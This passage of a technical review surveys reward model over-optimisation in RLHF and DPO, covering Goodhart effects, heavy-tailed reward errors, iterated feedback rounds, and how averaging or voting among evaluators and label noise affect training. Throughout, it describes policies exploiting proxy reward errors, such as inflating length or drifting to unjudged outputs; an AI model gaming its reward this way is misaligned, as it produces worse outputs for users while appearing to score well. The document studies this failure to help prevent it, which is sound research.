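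Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost the same and b shrank, so the decline came later. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not improve the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

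Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher level than the smaller one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same result, so the same KL value does not indicate the same amount of optimisation under both methods.

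The KL penalty made training settle closer to the starting model, but at any given divergence from that model, the gold score was no higher than without a penalty. Stopping training early would have given the same result. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, and they ran most of their experiments with no penalty.

In this experiment, the response with the higher gold score won every comparison, so no errors came from careless evaluators or from disagreement between them. Over-optimisation still happened, because the proxies made errors when generalising from 90,000 comparisons to responses unlike any they had seen. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what evaluators choose and what people want, which would add to the problem in practice.

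### Why the true reward falls

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that differ from the training data. Their example is length. Suppose that no response in the training data exceeds 300 words, and that the longer ones are better. The reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. As training pushes the policy towards 600 and then 1,200 words, the score keeps rising, although readers stopped benefiting long before. The error is now systematic, and it grows as the policy moves away from the data. This kind of failure is called "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao and colleagues connect b in the fitted curves with this failure, and the shortfall of a relative to the slope of the proxy score with ordinary selection on error.

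The KL penalty is meant to limit the damage by keeping the policy near the data. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can't limit the damage if the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as t grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while many quantities in finance are heavy-tailed.

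The penalty fails if, for example, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for any t above 1. Suppose a policy produces a response with an error above 1,000 once in every hundred attempts, and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average score rises by about 15, and its KL divergence is only about 0.15. Another policy produces a response with an error above a million once in 100,000 attempts. Its average score also rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. By going further into the tail, a policy can raise its average score by any amount with almost no KL divergence, while its responses are on average no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000, and even a tiny penalty would rule it out.

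The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random token sequences and of ordinary text from a chat model, and most of the distributions looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Returning the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search was not exhaustive, and they note that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

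By contrast, "Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, a true reward with no upper limit grows without bound as the KL penalty approaches zero. The paper therefore suggests that over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment may have come from a dependence between error and true reward. For example, responses that activate the wrong features in a reward model may also tend to be bad.

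The error can depend on true quality without being biased. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, true quality has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses exactly, except for middling ones, with quality between −1 and 1, to which it adds an unbiased error with a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. Those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because 97% of them are middling responses with large positive errors. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the average quality of the selected responses, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails.

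### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO still over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. The training used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then judged how often the models' summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

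As the models moved further from their starting point, the win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest constraints, the models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about as well. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest was more robust. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

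Developers can't easily detect the decline from the training statistics. Under DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's implicit reward picked the preferred response had almost no relationship to the quality of its summaries. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but the win rate still fell at large divergences.

A bad policy can minimise the DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of responses that appear in the data. Suppose there are three possible responses, and the starting model is equally likely to write each. One evaluator prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the data contain only these two labels. The loss is then at its minimum whenever the policy gives the first two responses equal probability. A policy that writes each of them half of the time achieves this, but so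 does one that writes each of them 1% of the time and the third response, which nobody has judged, 98% of the time. In a small simulation with a single preference, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods moved probability from the responses in the data to responses outside it.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) notes that DPO can leave a model worse than it was before training. Errors independent of the response could not cause this, so DPO must also make errors that depend on the response.

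### Repeated rounds of feedback

If the trouble is that the policy leaves the region where the reward model has data, an obvious response is to collect new data there. Developers sample responses from the improved policy, have them labelled, train a new reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, and the coefficients stay the same in each, then the gain is

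R = d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

This adds b·d·ln k compared with a single round. Going from one round to two adds about 0.69·b·d, and adding the same amount again takes two more rounds. The part of the shortfall that comes from ordinary selection on error, which affects a, does not shrink.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran iterated RLHF for four rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, their proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Every variant of the method they used still showed some over-optimisation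 after the fourth.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, and clearly better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model in every round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies gave steady progress, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover, so new feedback seems to be better at preventing over-optimisation than at reversing it.

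### How much optimisation the data can support

More labels make a reward model safer to optimise, but Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL budget of K, trained on M comparisons, can then improve on the starting model by at most

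σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit has two sources. Moving a policy by a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ·√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of the reward. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gain grows roughly with the square root of the divergence. The other source is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the relevant responses. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ·√(2·ln N) above the average.

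The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify an increase of only about 2.3 nats. Beyond that budget, optimisation selects among responses that the labels do not help distinguish.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, sampled up to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in ln M accounted for 99.0%, so the evidence supports some kind of logarithmic growth more strongly than it supports the square root. The same pattern appeared when they added noise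 to the labels. They did not test the law with human evaluators, or with a policy whose parameters change during training.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the reward model that agrees most often with held-out labels can be the wrong one to choose. The reward models were language models that read two short stories and named the better one, some straight away and others after writing out their reasoning. A gold model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels. The reward models then trained policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the reward model to compare.

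The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size on the fixed test set than those that answered directly. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the reasoning judges reached a lower peak in the gold model's ratings. These are Elo ratings, which turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into points. From its peak to the end of training, the average policy lost 130 points with a reasoning judge and 60 with a direct one. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 68% of the time with a reasoning judge and 59% with a direct one.

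Further training could make the same judge more accurate on test pairs but less effective at training a policy. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The test pairs were stories by people, whereas during policy training the judge compared stories by a policy that was changing in response to its verdicts, so accuracy on the test pairs is an incomplete guide to accuracy during policy training. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself was the cause.

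Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak rating was 1,488 for a direct judge of the same size and 1,719 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Loosening the KL constraint also helped. The smallest β tested, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, so these runs had not reached the point where a tighter constraint would have raised it.

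A high gold rating did not guarantee good writing. In one of the runs with a direct judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. Raychev and colleagues also used a different, larger language model to compare stories from policies trained with the two types of judge. It chose the story from the direct-judge policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ratings. The gold model was a direct judge from the same family, so its ratings may have been biased towards policies trained with similar judges.

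## What the mean of several evaluators changes in training

Part of a reward model's error comes from chance in who judged each pair, since another person might have given the opposite label. Averaging several people's judgements of the same pair reduces this error. The size of the reduction depends on how developers record the votes and whether the evaluators tend to make the same mistakes.

### Five votes on one pair

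Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B. Developers ask five people chosen at random, and can record one person's choice, the majority choice, or the share of the five who chose A.

| Label | Average value | Standard deviation | How often it favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator's choice | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Majority of five | 0.94 | 0.23 | 5.8% |
| Mean of five | 0.80 | 0.18 | 5.8% |

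One person's choice is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The mean of five independent choices has a fifth of that variance. For the majority label, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, give a formula that adds up the chances of three, four or five votes for B:

10·0.2³·0.8² + 5·0.2⁴·0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058.

According to *Diverging Preferences*, majority voting is the standard way to combine several preference labels. The majority label and the mean favour the unpopular side equally often. But the majority label is the same for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote, while the mean is 0.6 for the first and 1 for the second.

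### Why the mean leaves the target alone

For any fixed reward gap Δ, the cross-entropy loss is linear in the label, so the average loss over several labels equals the loss for their average. If four of five evaluators choose A, the average loss over five separate records is −0.8·ln σ(Δ) − 0.2·ln(1 − σ(Δ)), which is also the loss for one record with the label 0.8. Training on every vote separately is therefore the same as training on the mean, except for how much weight each pair gets.

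The same argument applies to single labels when data are unlimited. A label that is 1 for 80% of evaluators has an expected value of 0.8, so its expected loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, as it is for the mean. Averaging removes variance without changing what the reward model is trained to learn. A developer who switches from single labels to means still gets a reward that ranks responses by Borda count and does not reflect how strongly people feel. With a small β, the policy still nearly always gives the majority's answer.

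Majority labels do change the target, because their expected value is 0.94 instead of 0.8.

| Share preferring A | Gap from single labels or means | Gap from majorities of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.79 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.75 |

Majority voting roughly doubles every gap in reward. The best policy depends on the reward divided by β, so a developer who adopts majority voting and keeps the old β optimises about twice as hard, as if they had halved β. With β = 1 and a starting model that is equally likely to write either response, an 80% preference for A gives it odds of 4 to 1 under mean labels and 16 to 1 under majority labels.

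Voting can also reorder the responses. In the earlier example, response a had the highest mean utility, but b won the Borda count by 0.60 to 0.57. With majorities of three evaluators, b still leads by 0.61 to 0.60, but with majorities of five, a leads by 0.62 to 0.60. Here voting happens to favour the response with the higher mean utility, but where four people mildly prefer A and a fifth strongly prefers B, voting widens A's lead.

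### The statistical cost of voting, and a defence of it

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, compared training on all labels with training on majority labels. In their basic model, m evaluators label each item independently, and the probability of each choice depends on the same underlying score, which a learner tries to recover. If the learner uses all the labels, the variance of its ranking error falls in proportion to 1/m, and the learned scores have the right scale. With majority labels, the variance falls only in proportion to 1/√m, and the scores are too large by a factor that grows with √m.

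The loss arises because a large panel's majority verdict is almost certain in advance unless opinion is nearly even. Most majority labels therefore contain little information about how large a preference is. Cheng and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the scale from majority labels without information about both how many people voted and how their choices depend on the score. Users of a public dataset that contains only majority verdicts may not have that information.

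They tested these predictions on two sets of photographs. The first has 108 pictures of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from crowd workers. Training on all the labels gave fewer classification errors and more accurate probabilities than training on only the majority label for each picture. The second, CIFAR-10H, has 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each. On the full set, the two methods barely differed, because the labels were unanimous for more than 80% of the images. On the 441 images where at most 90% of people agreed, using all the labels was again better. Preference data probably resemble these disputed images more than the full set, since two evaluators of the same pair typically agree only 60–75% of the time.

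Majority voting has an advantage when the learner's model of choice is wrong, such as when evaluators differ in how reliably they choose or their choices do not follow the assumed curve. Cheng and colleagues show that, in these cases, adding evaluators for a fixed number of items eventually stops improving the all-labels estimate, while the majority estimate keeps improving slowly. This matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry curve is an assumption about how people choose. Using all the labels regains its advantage if developers can estimate each evaluator's reliability and build it into the loss.

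The case for voting is stronger when one answer is correct and the evaluators who disagree with it have made a mistake. The ideal label for such a pair is 1, and 0.94 is closer to it than 0.8. Wei and colleagues find that even in this situation, separate labels are preferable when errors are frequent or evaluators are few. With an error rate of 40% and three evaluators, the majority is wrong 35% of the time, so voting removes few errors and discards the margin. Their theorems compare worst-case bounds, so they show which conditions favour each method but don't give a reliable threshold for a real dataset.

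### What happens to a pair seen only once

Real data are limited, and the reward model usually sees each pair with one label. If the model is flexible enough to set the gap for this pair without affecting any other, a label of 1 pushes the gap up without limit, while a label of 0.8 stops it at 1.39.

Each push equals the label minus the probability that the model already assigns to A. At a gap of 3, this probability is 95%, so a label of 1 pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.05, while a label of 0.8 pulls it back with a strength of 0.15. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) derives the same stopping rule for DPO with soft labels, but recommends a different loss, which weakens the push from disputed pairs.

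However, five evaluators do not always produce the label 0.8 for a pair on which 80% of people prefer A. The table lists their possible votes.

| Votes for A | Probability | Mean label | Gap at which training stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 1.0 | No limit |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0.4 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.0 | No limit, in favour of B |

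In about a third of cases, the vote is unanimous and the gap grows without limit, as it does with a single label. Adding one imaginary vote for each side before taking the mean prevents this. Five votes out of five then become six out of seven, and the gap stops growing at 1.79. The added votes shift the target slightly towards an even split, but the shift shrinks as the panel grows.

An actual reward model shares its parameters across all pairs, so similar pairs with opposite labels also limit the gap. Soft labels help most where the model has few similar pairs to learn from.

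A finite gap can still allow a large change in the policy. At β = 0.1, a gap of 1.39 corresponds to the odds of about a million to 1 given earlier.

### An experiment with finer labels

Liu and colleagues present a theorem and an experiment on labels between 0 and 1. They mainly consider one person giving a graded answer, such as "slightly better", but the theory also applies to the mean of several people's choices.

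The only assumption about the labels is that they are unbiased, meaning that for any pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. If that share is 0.8 and labels can be 0, 0.5 or 1, evaluators could satisfy the assumption by answering 0.5 in 40% of cases and 1 in 60%. The standard deviation of the labels is then 0.24, compared with 0.40 if evaluators can only answer 0 or 1. The mean of several randomly chosen evaluators' choices satisfies the assumption automatically if each person reports a real preference.

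Graded answers, such as "slightly better", need more care. Liu and colleagues suggest telling evaluators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Evaluators must then predict other people's opinions, and their predictions may be wrong on average.

The theorem concerns Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit noise. The test is to assign each training example a plus or minus sign at random and find the model in the class whose losses line up best with the signs. If some model in the class fits well whatever the signs are, a low training loss is weak evidence of good performance on new data. Liu and colleagues prove that finer unbiased labels never increase this complexity, and that plain choices have the highest complexity of all unbiased labels.

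The proof relies on the loss being linear. Each model's fit to the random signs is therefore linear in the labels, so the best fit over all models is a convex function of them. By Jensen's inequality, replacing noisy labels with their average cannot raise the expected value of a convex function. The result extends to panels of different sizes. If three people are picked at random from a panel of five, their expected mean is the mean of all five, so the larger panel's label counts as the finer one. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement.

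They used a public dataset of about 77,000 pairs of responses. They took a probability for each pair from a 27-billion-parameter reward model and scaled these probabilities to cluster around 60–70%. From these they made four kinds of label: a random 0 or 1 drawn with the given probability, three levels, five levels, and the exact probability, which they call the oracle. They then trained two small language models as reward models, five times with each kind of label. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better response, both on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on the RewardBench benchmark.

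| Label | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On familiar data, the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, the oracle labels improved accuracy by about five percentage points. The RewardBench result is more relevant to over-optimisation because training moves the policy away from the reward model's training data. With the hinge loss, another common loss function, the Llama model gained only about two points on RewardBench.

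The experiment drew its binary labels independently at random from the reward model's own probabilities, so the assumption that labels are unbiased held by construction. It used no human evaluators and did not test averages over several evaluators. For a pair with a 65% preference, the standard deviation of the label would be 0.48 for one binary choice, 0.23 for three levels, 0.21 for the mean of five people's binary choices and 0.15 for five levels. If label noise is what matters, the mean of five evaluators should perform about as well as the three-level labels did, but it would need five times as many judgements as the binary labels.

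In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the proportion of tied pairs among 32,768 training examples. Without ties, the Gemma model's predictions had an average loss of 6.48 against the oracle's probabilities, whereas always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.69. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the loss fell to 0.60, and accuracy on the same dataset rose from 93.6% to 94.7%. Evidently the model trained only on clear-cut labels was extremely overconfident. Developers who drop disputed pairs to clean their data may therefore be removing the examples that keep reward gaps small. When all the pairs were ties, both models' accuracy fell below 50%.

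### Errors that evaluators share

Liu and colleagues illustrate the wisdom of crowds with a competition that Francis Galton described in 1907. Visitors to an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true figure, because high and low guesses cancelled out. If the ox had looked to everyone 50 pounds heavier than it was, the average would have been about 50 pounds too high, no matter how many people guessed.

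Suppose each of m evaluators makes an error with variance σ², and any two evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error contains m individual variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by m²:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²]/m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

As m grows, the second part approaches zero and ρσ² remains. The average of m such evaluators is as accurate as the average of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of evaluators is at most as accurate as averaging two independent ones.

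The table shows how this variance affects selection, using the previous section's formula for how much of a high score is real. It gives the expected true gain of a response that scores 2 above average, if true rewards and each evaluator's errors both have a variance of 1.

| Evaluators | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.23 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 1.60 | 1.31 |
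| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 |

Averaging four evaluators with independent errors, instead of using one, raises the gain from 1 to 1.6. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the same gain takes sixteen evaluators, and at 0.5 no number of evaluators is enough.

The correlation is easiest to measure on tasks with known answers, where researchers can count errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures it for a panel of nine language models. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were right on 29% of the items and wrong on 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been below one.

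The nine judges also shared a bias towards the label "contradiction". Choosing it too readily accounted for about half of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Adding a tenth judge with the same bias would not have corrected it.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Their average correlation was 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel was still more accurate than its best member, but adding another model family improved it more than adding another prompt.

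These figures come from language models, and human evaluators may share fewer errors. Human agreement rates don't show whether they do, because people agree when they make the same mistake as well as when they are right. For instance, everyone on a panel might mistake length for thoroughness or prefer an answer that flatters them.

Suppose responses A and B are equally good but A is longer, and its length adds 1 to the reward each evaluator perceives in A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each evaluator picks A 73% of the time. The expected mean label is 0.73 for any number of evaluators, so the reward model learns a gap of 1 in favour of the longer response. Adding evaluators only makes the estimate of this gap more precise. With majority labels the bias grows, because a majority of five evaluators picks A 88% of the time.

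Optimisation then amplifies the error. If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, a false reward gap of 1 makes A about 20,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. Collecting more pairs doesn't help either if evaluators favour length in those too. A reward model already averages out much of the independent noise by learning from many similar pairs, so shared errors may make up most of the remaining error in a large dataset. To reduce them, developers would need evaluators who make different mistakes, or instructions and checks aimed at the specific bias.

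### More labels per pair, or more pairs

All the comparisons so far hold the number of pairs fixed. With a fixed budget, the developer has to choose between labelling one pair five times and labelling five pairs once each.

The theory of Cheng and colleagues suggests an answer. With n items and m labels for each, the variance of the all-labels estimate is proportional to

(L + V/m)/n,

where V comes from the randomness of individual choices and L from any mismatch between the assumed model of choice and the real one. A budget of N labels means that n = N/m, so the variance becomes (mL + V)/N. If the model of choice is correct, L is zero and the allocation makes no difference. Otherwise, one label per item is best. Repeated labels reduce the noise in individual choices, but so do new items, which also show the model more of the variety in the data. With majority voting, repeats are worse,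 because the variance for a fixed budget grows roughly with √m.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reach a similar conclusion for classification with a correct answer. Their error bound rises with the square root of the number of labels per example, because repeated labels leave fewer examples, but falls as the repeats make each label more certain. They conclude that labelling each example once is optimal if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. The 73% agreement found for InstructGPT would result if 84% of evaluators preferred the same response in every pair, and evaluators would then just pass this threshold. The comparison is loose, because a minority preference is not necessarily an error.

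Khetan and colleagues also tested the idea on real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which workers marked objects. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, labelling as many photographs as possible once each gave the best results. Their method estimates each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with the predictions of the model being trained, so it does not need several people to label the same photograph. In a simulation with many unreliable workers, collecting up to five labels per image improved the results of an older method that lacks this step. Repeated labels are therefore more useful when developers have no other way to identify careless evaluators.

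None of these results is about preference data, where adding more pairs eventually stops helping. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 carefully selected pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The selection combined human and automatic judgements, so this is evidence that label quality matters in general, not that averaging helps. Human annotation in the project cost $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so 30,000 judgements would cost $3,000 to $21,000 at those prices.

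*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that the best mix of good and weak labels depended on the budget. The researchers fine-tuned language models on five question-answering tasks, with good labels priced at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best up to $64, a mixture worked best in part of the range between $64 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. A small budget buys too few good labels to train the model properly. Once the budget covers enough of them, the errors in the weak labels matter more than their number. The mean of five evaluators costs five times as much as one label, rather than ten times, so the best choice would probably change at different budgets for preference data.

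Fewer pairs also support less optimisation. Under the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues, a fifth as many comparisons lowers the justified KL divergence by about 1.6 nats. Their formula assumes noiseless labels, so the lower noise from using five evaluators could offset some of this loss.

Test data have a different purpose, which is to show reliably whether one model is better than another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) examined seven datasets and found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can make such comparisons more reproducible. A rater's answers to different items are not independent, because that person's habits affect all of them. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for this, the best number of raters per item rose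 from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

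## Whether cleaner labels reduce over-optimisation

Averaging several evaluators makes labels less random, but this reduces over-optimisation only to the extent that random labels cause it. The most direct test of that link, from 2023, used simulated evaluators.

### Adding noise on purpose

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) simulated crowdworkers cheaply by prompting OpenAI's models to compare pairs of responses. Of its 13 evaluators, five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on an older model, Davinci003. The prompts varied, and two of them told the model to prefer long or short responses. To imitate people's inconsistency, the researchers also flipped each training label with a probability of 25% by replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, which also halved the cost.

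The labels covered 10,000 pairs of responses from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The researchers trained reward models on these labels, optimised against the reward models with PPO and best-of-n sampling, and measured how often the resulting responses beat Davinci003's. With labels from human crowdworkers, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. Labels from the noisy pool produced the same pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not.

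The table compares the label sources by variability, which is how often one judgement differs from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels | Variability | Did the win rate eventually fall? |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 simulated evaluators | 0.26 | No |
| Human crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated evaluators, 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 | Yes |

The noisy pool differs from the single prompt in using thirteen evaluators and in flipping some labels. Dubois and colleagues tested these two changes separately with best-of-n sampling. Without flips, the win rate kept rising with n, whether the labels came from one evaluator or thirteen. With flips, the win rate seemed to decline even with a single evaluator's labels, and the decline was strongest with the full pool. They conclude that the flips caused most of the decline.

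They then tried four flip rates. Over-optimisation grew roughly in step with the rate, and 25% was the lowest rate at which it appeared.

A short calculation shows how much information the flips destroy. If a share p of evaluators prefers A and a fraction f of labels is flipped, then the recorded labels favour A with probability

(1 − 2f)·p + f.

The flips multiply every difference between shares by 1 − 2f. The Borda count is an average of such shares, so with unlimited data the flips would not change the ranking of responses. With limited data, the reward model has to detect a smaller difference in labels that are at least as variable, so the same precision takes at least 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels.

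| Labels flipped | Labels needed for the same precision | Clean labels that 10,000 are worth | Over-optimisation seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times as many | 10,000 | No |
| 17.5% | at least 2.4 times | at most 4,225 | No |
| 25% | at least 4 times | at most 2,500 | Yes |
| 35% | at least 11 times | at most 900 | Yes |

The minimum applies to pairs on which evaluators are evenly split. When 95% of evaluators agree on a pair, flipping 25% of the labels raises the number of labels needed about 17-fold.

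Averaging is best at removing independent flips. If three evaluators each err 25% of the time, their majority errs 15.6% of the time, which is below the 17.5% at which Dubois and colleagues saw no decline. This is encouraging for averaging, but the calculation assumes that real errors are independent, and using three evaluators triples the number of judgements. Dubois and colleagues did not test averaging.

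### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold reward model, the labels contained no noise, but the gold score still fell. Both findings can hold because label noise is only one source of error in a reward model. A reward model can also err because it has too few comparisons to learn from, has to score responses unlike its training data, or lacks the capacity to represent the true reward. The lack of capacity is built into such experiments because, as Coste and colleagues explain, researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic human preferences too complex for any finite network to capture.

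The two experiments also differed in scale. Gao and colleagues used proxies with at most 3 billion parameters and found that larger proxies decline later, whereas Dubois and colleagues started their AlpacaFarm reward models from a 7-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 responses, while Dubois and colleagues normally used 1,024. The curves without flips might also have turned down if the optimisation had continued. If so, noise makes the peak come earlier, and removing the noise only delays the decline.

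A rising curve is also weak evidence of improvement if the same evaluator supplied the labels and scored the results, as happened with the single GPT-4 prompt. Dubois and colleagues therefore had people compare some of the trained models with Davinci003.

| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before PPO | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43% |
| PPO on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
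| PPO on human labels | 55% |

Low noise in the labels was useful, but what they measured on average mattered more. Training on the consistent labels gained six percentage points, while training on the noisy simulated ones gained nothing. But human labels produced the best model, even though they were much more variable than GPT-4's. The GPT-4 evaluator agreed with the majority of three people about as often as another person did (65% versus 66% of the time). But a person's deviations from the majority are partly random, so they cancel over many labels, while GPT-4 tends to deviate in the same ways.

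### Noise and the quality of the final policy

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) varied the noise over a wider range, corrupting between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to hold helpful conversations. An 11-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels before corruption, and they also used it to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting model.

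When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Similarly, in the formula above, the number of labels needed rises from 2.8 to 6.3 times the noise-free number as noise goes from 20% to 30%, but from 25 to 100 times as it goes from 40% to 45%. Cleaning labels should therefore help most when they are close to random. Training improved on the starting model even at 45% noise, and only completely random labels made it worse.

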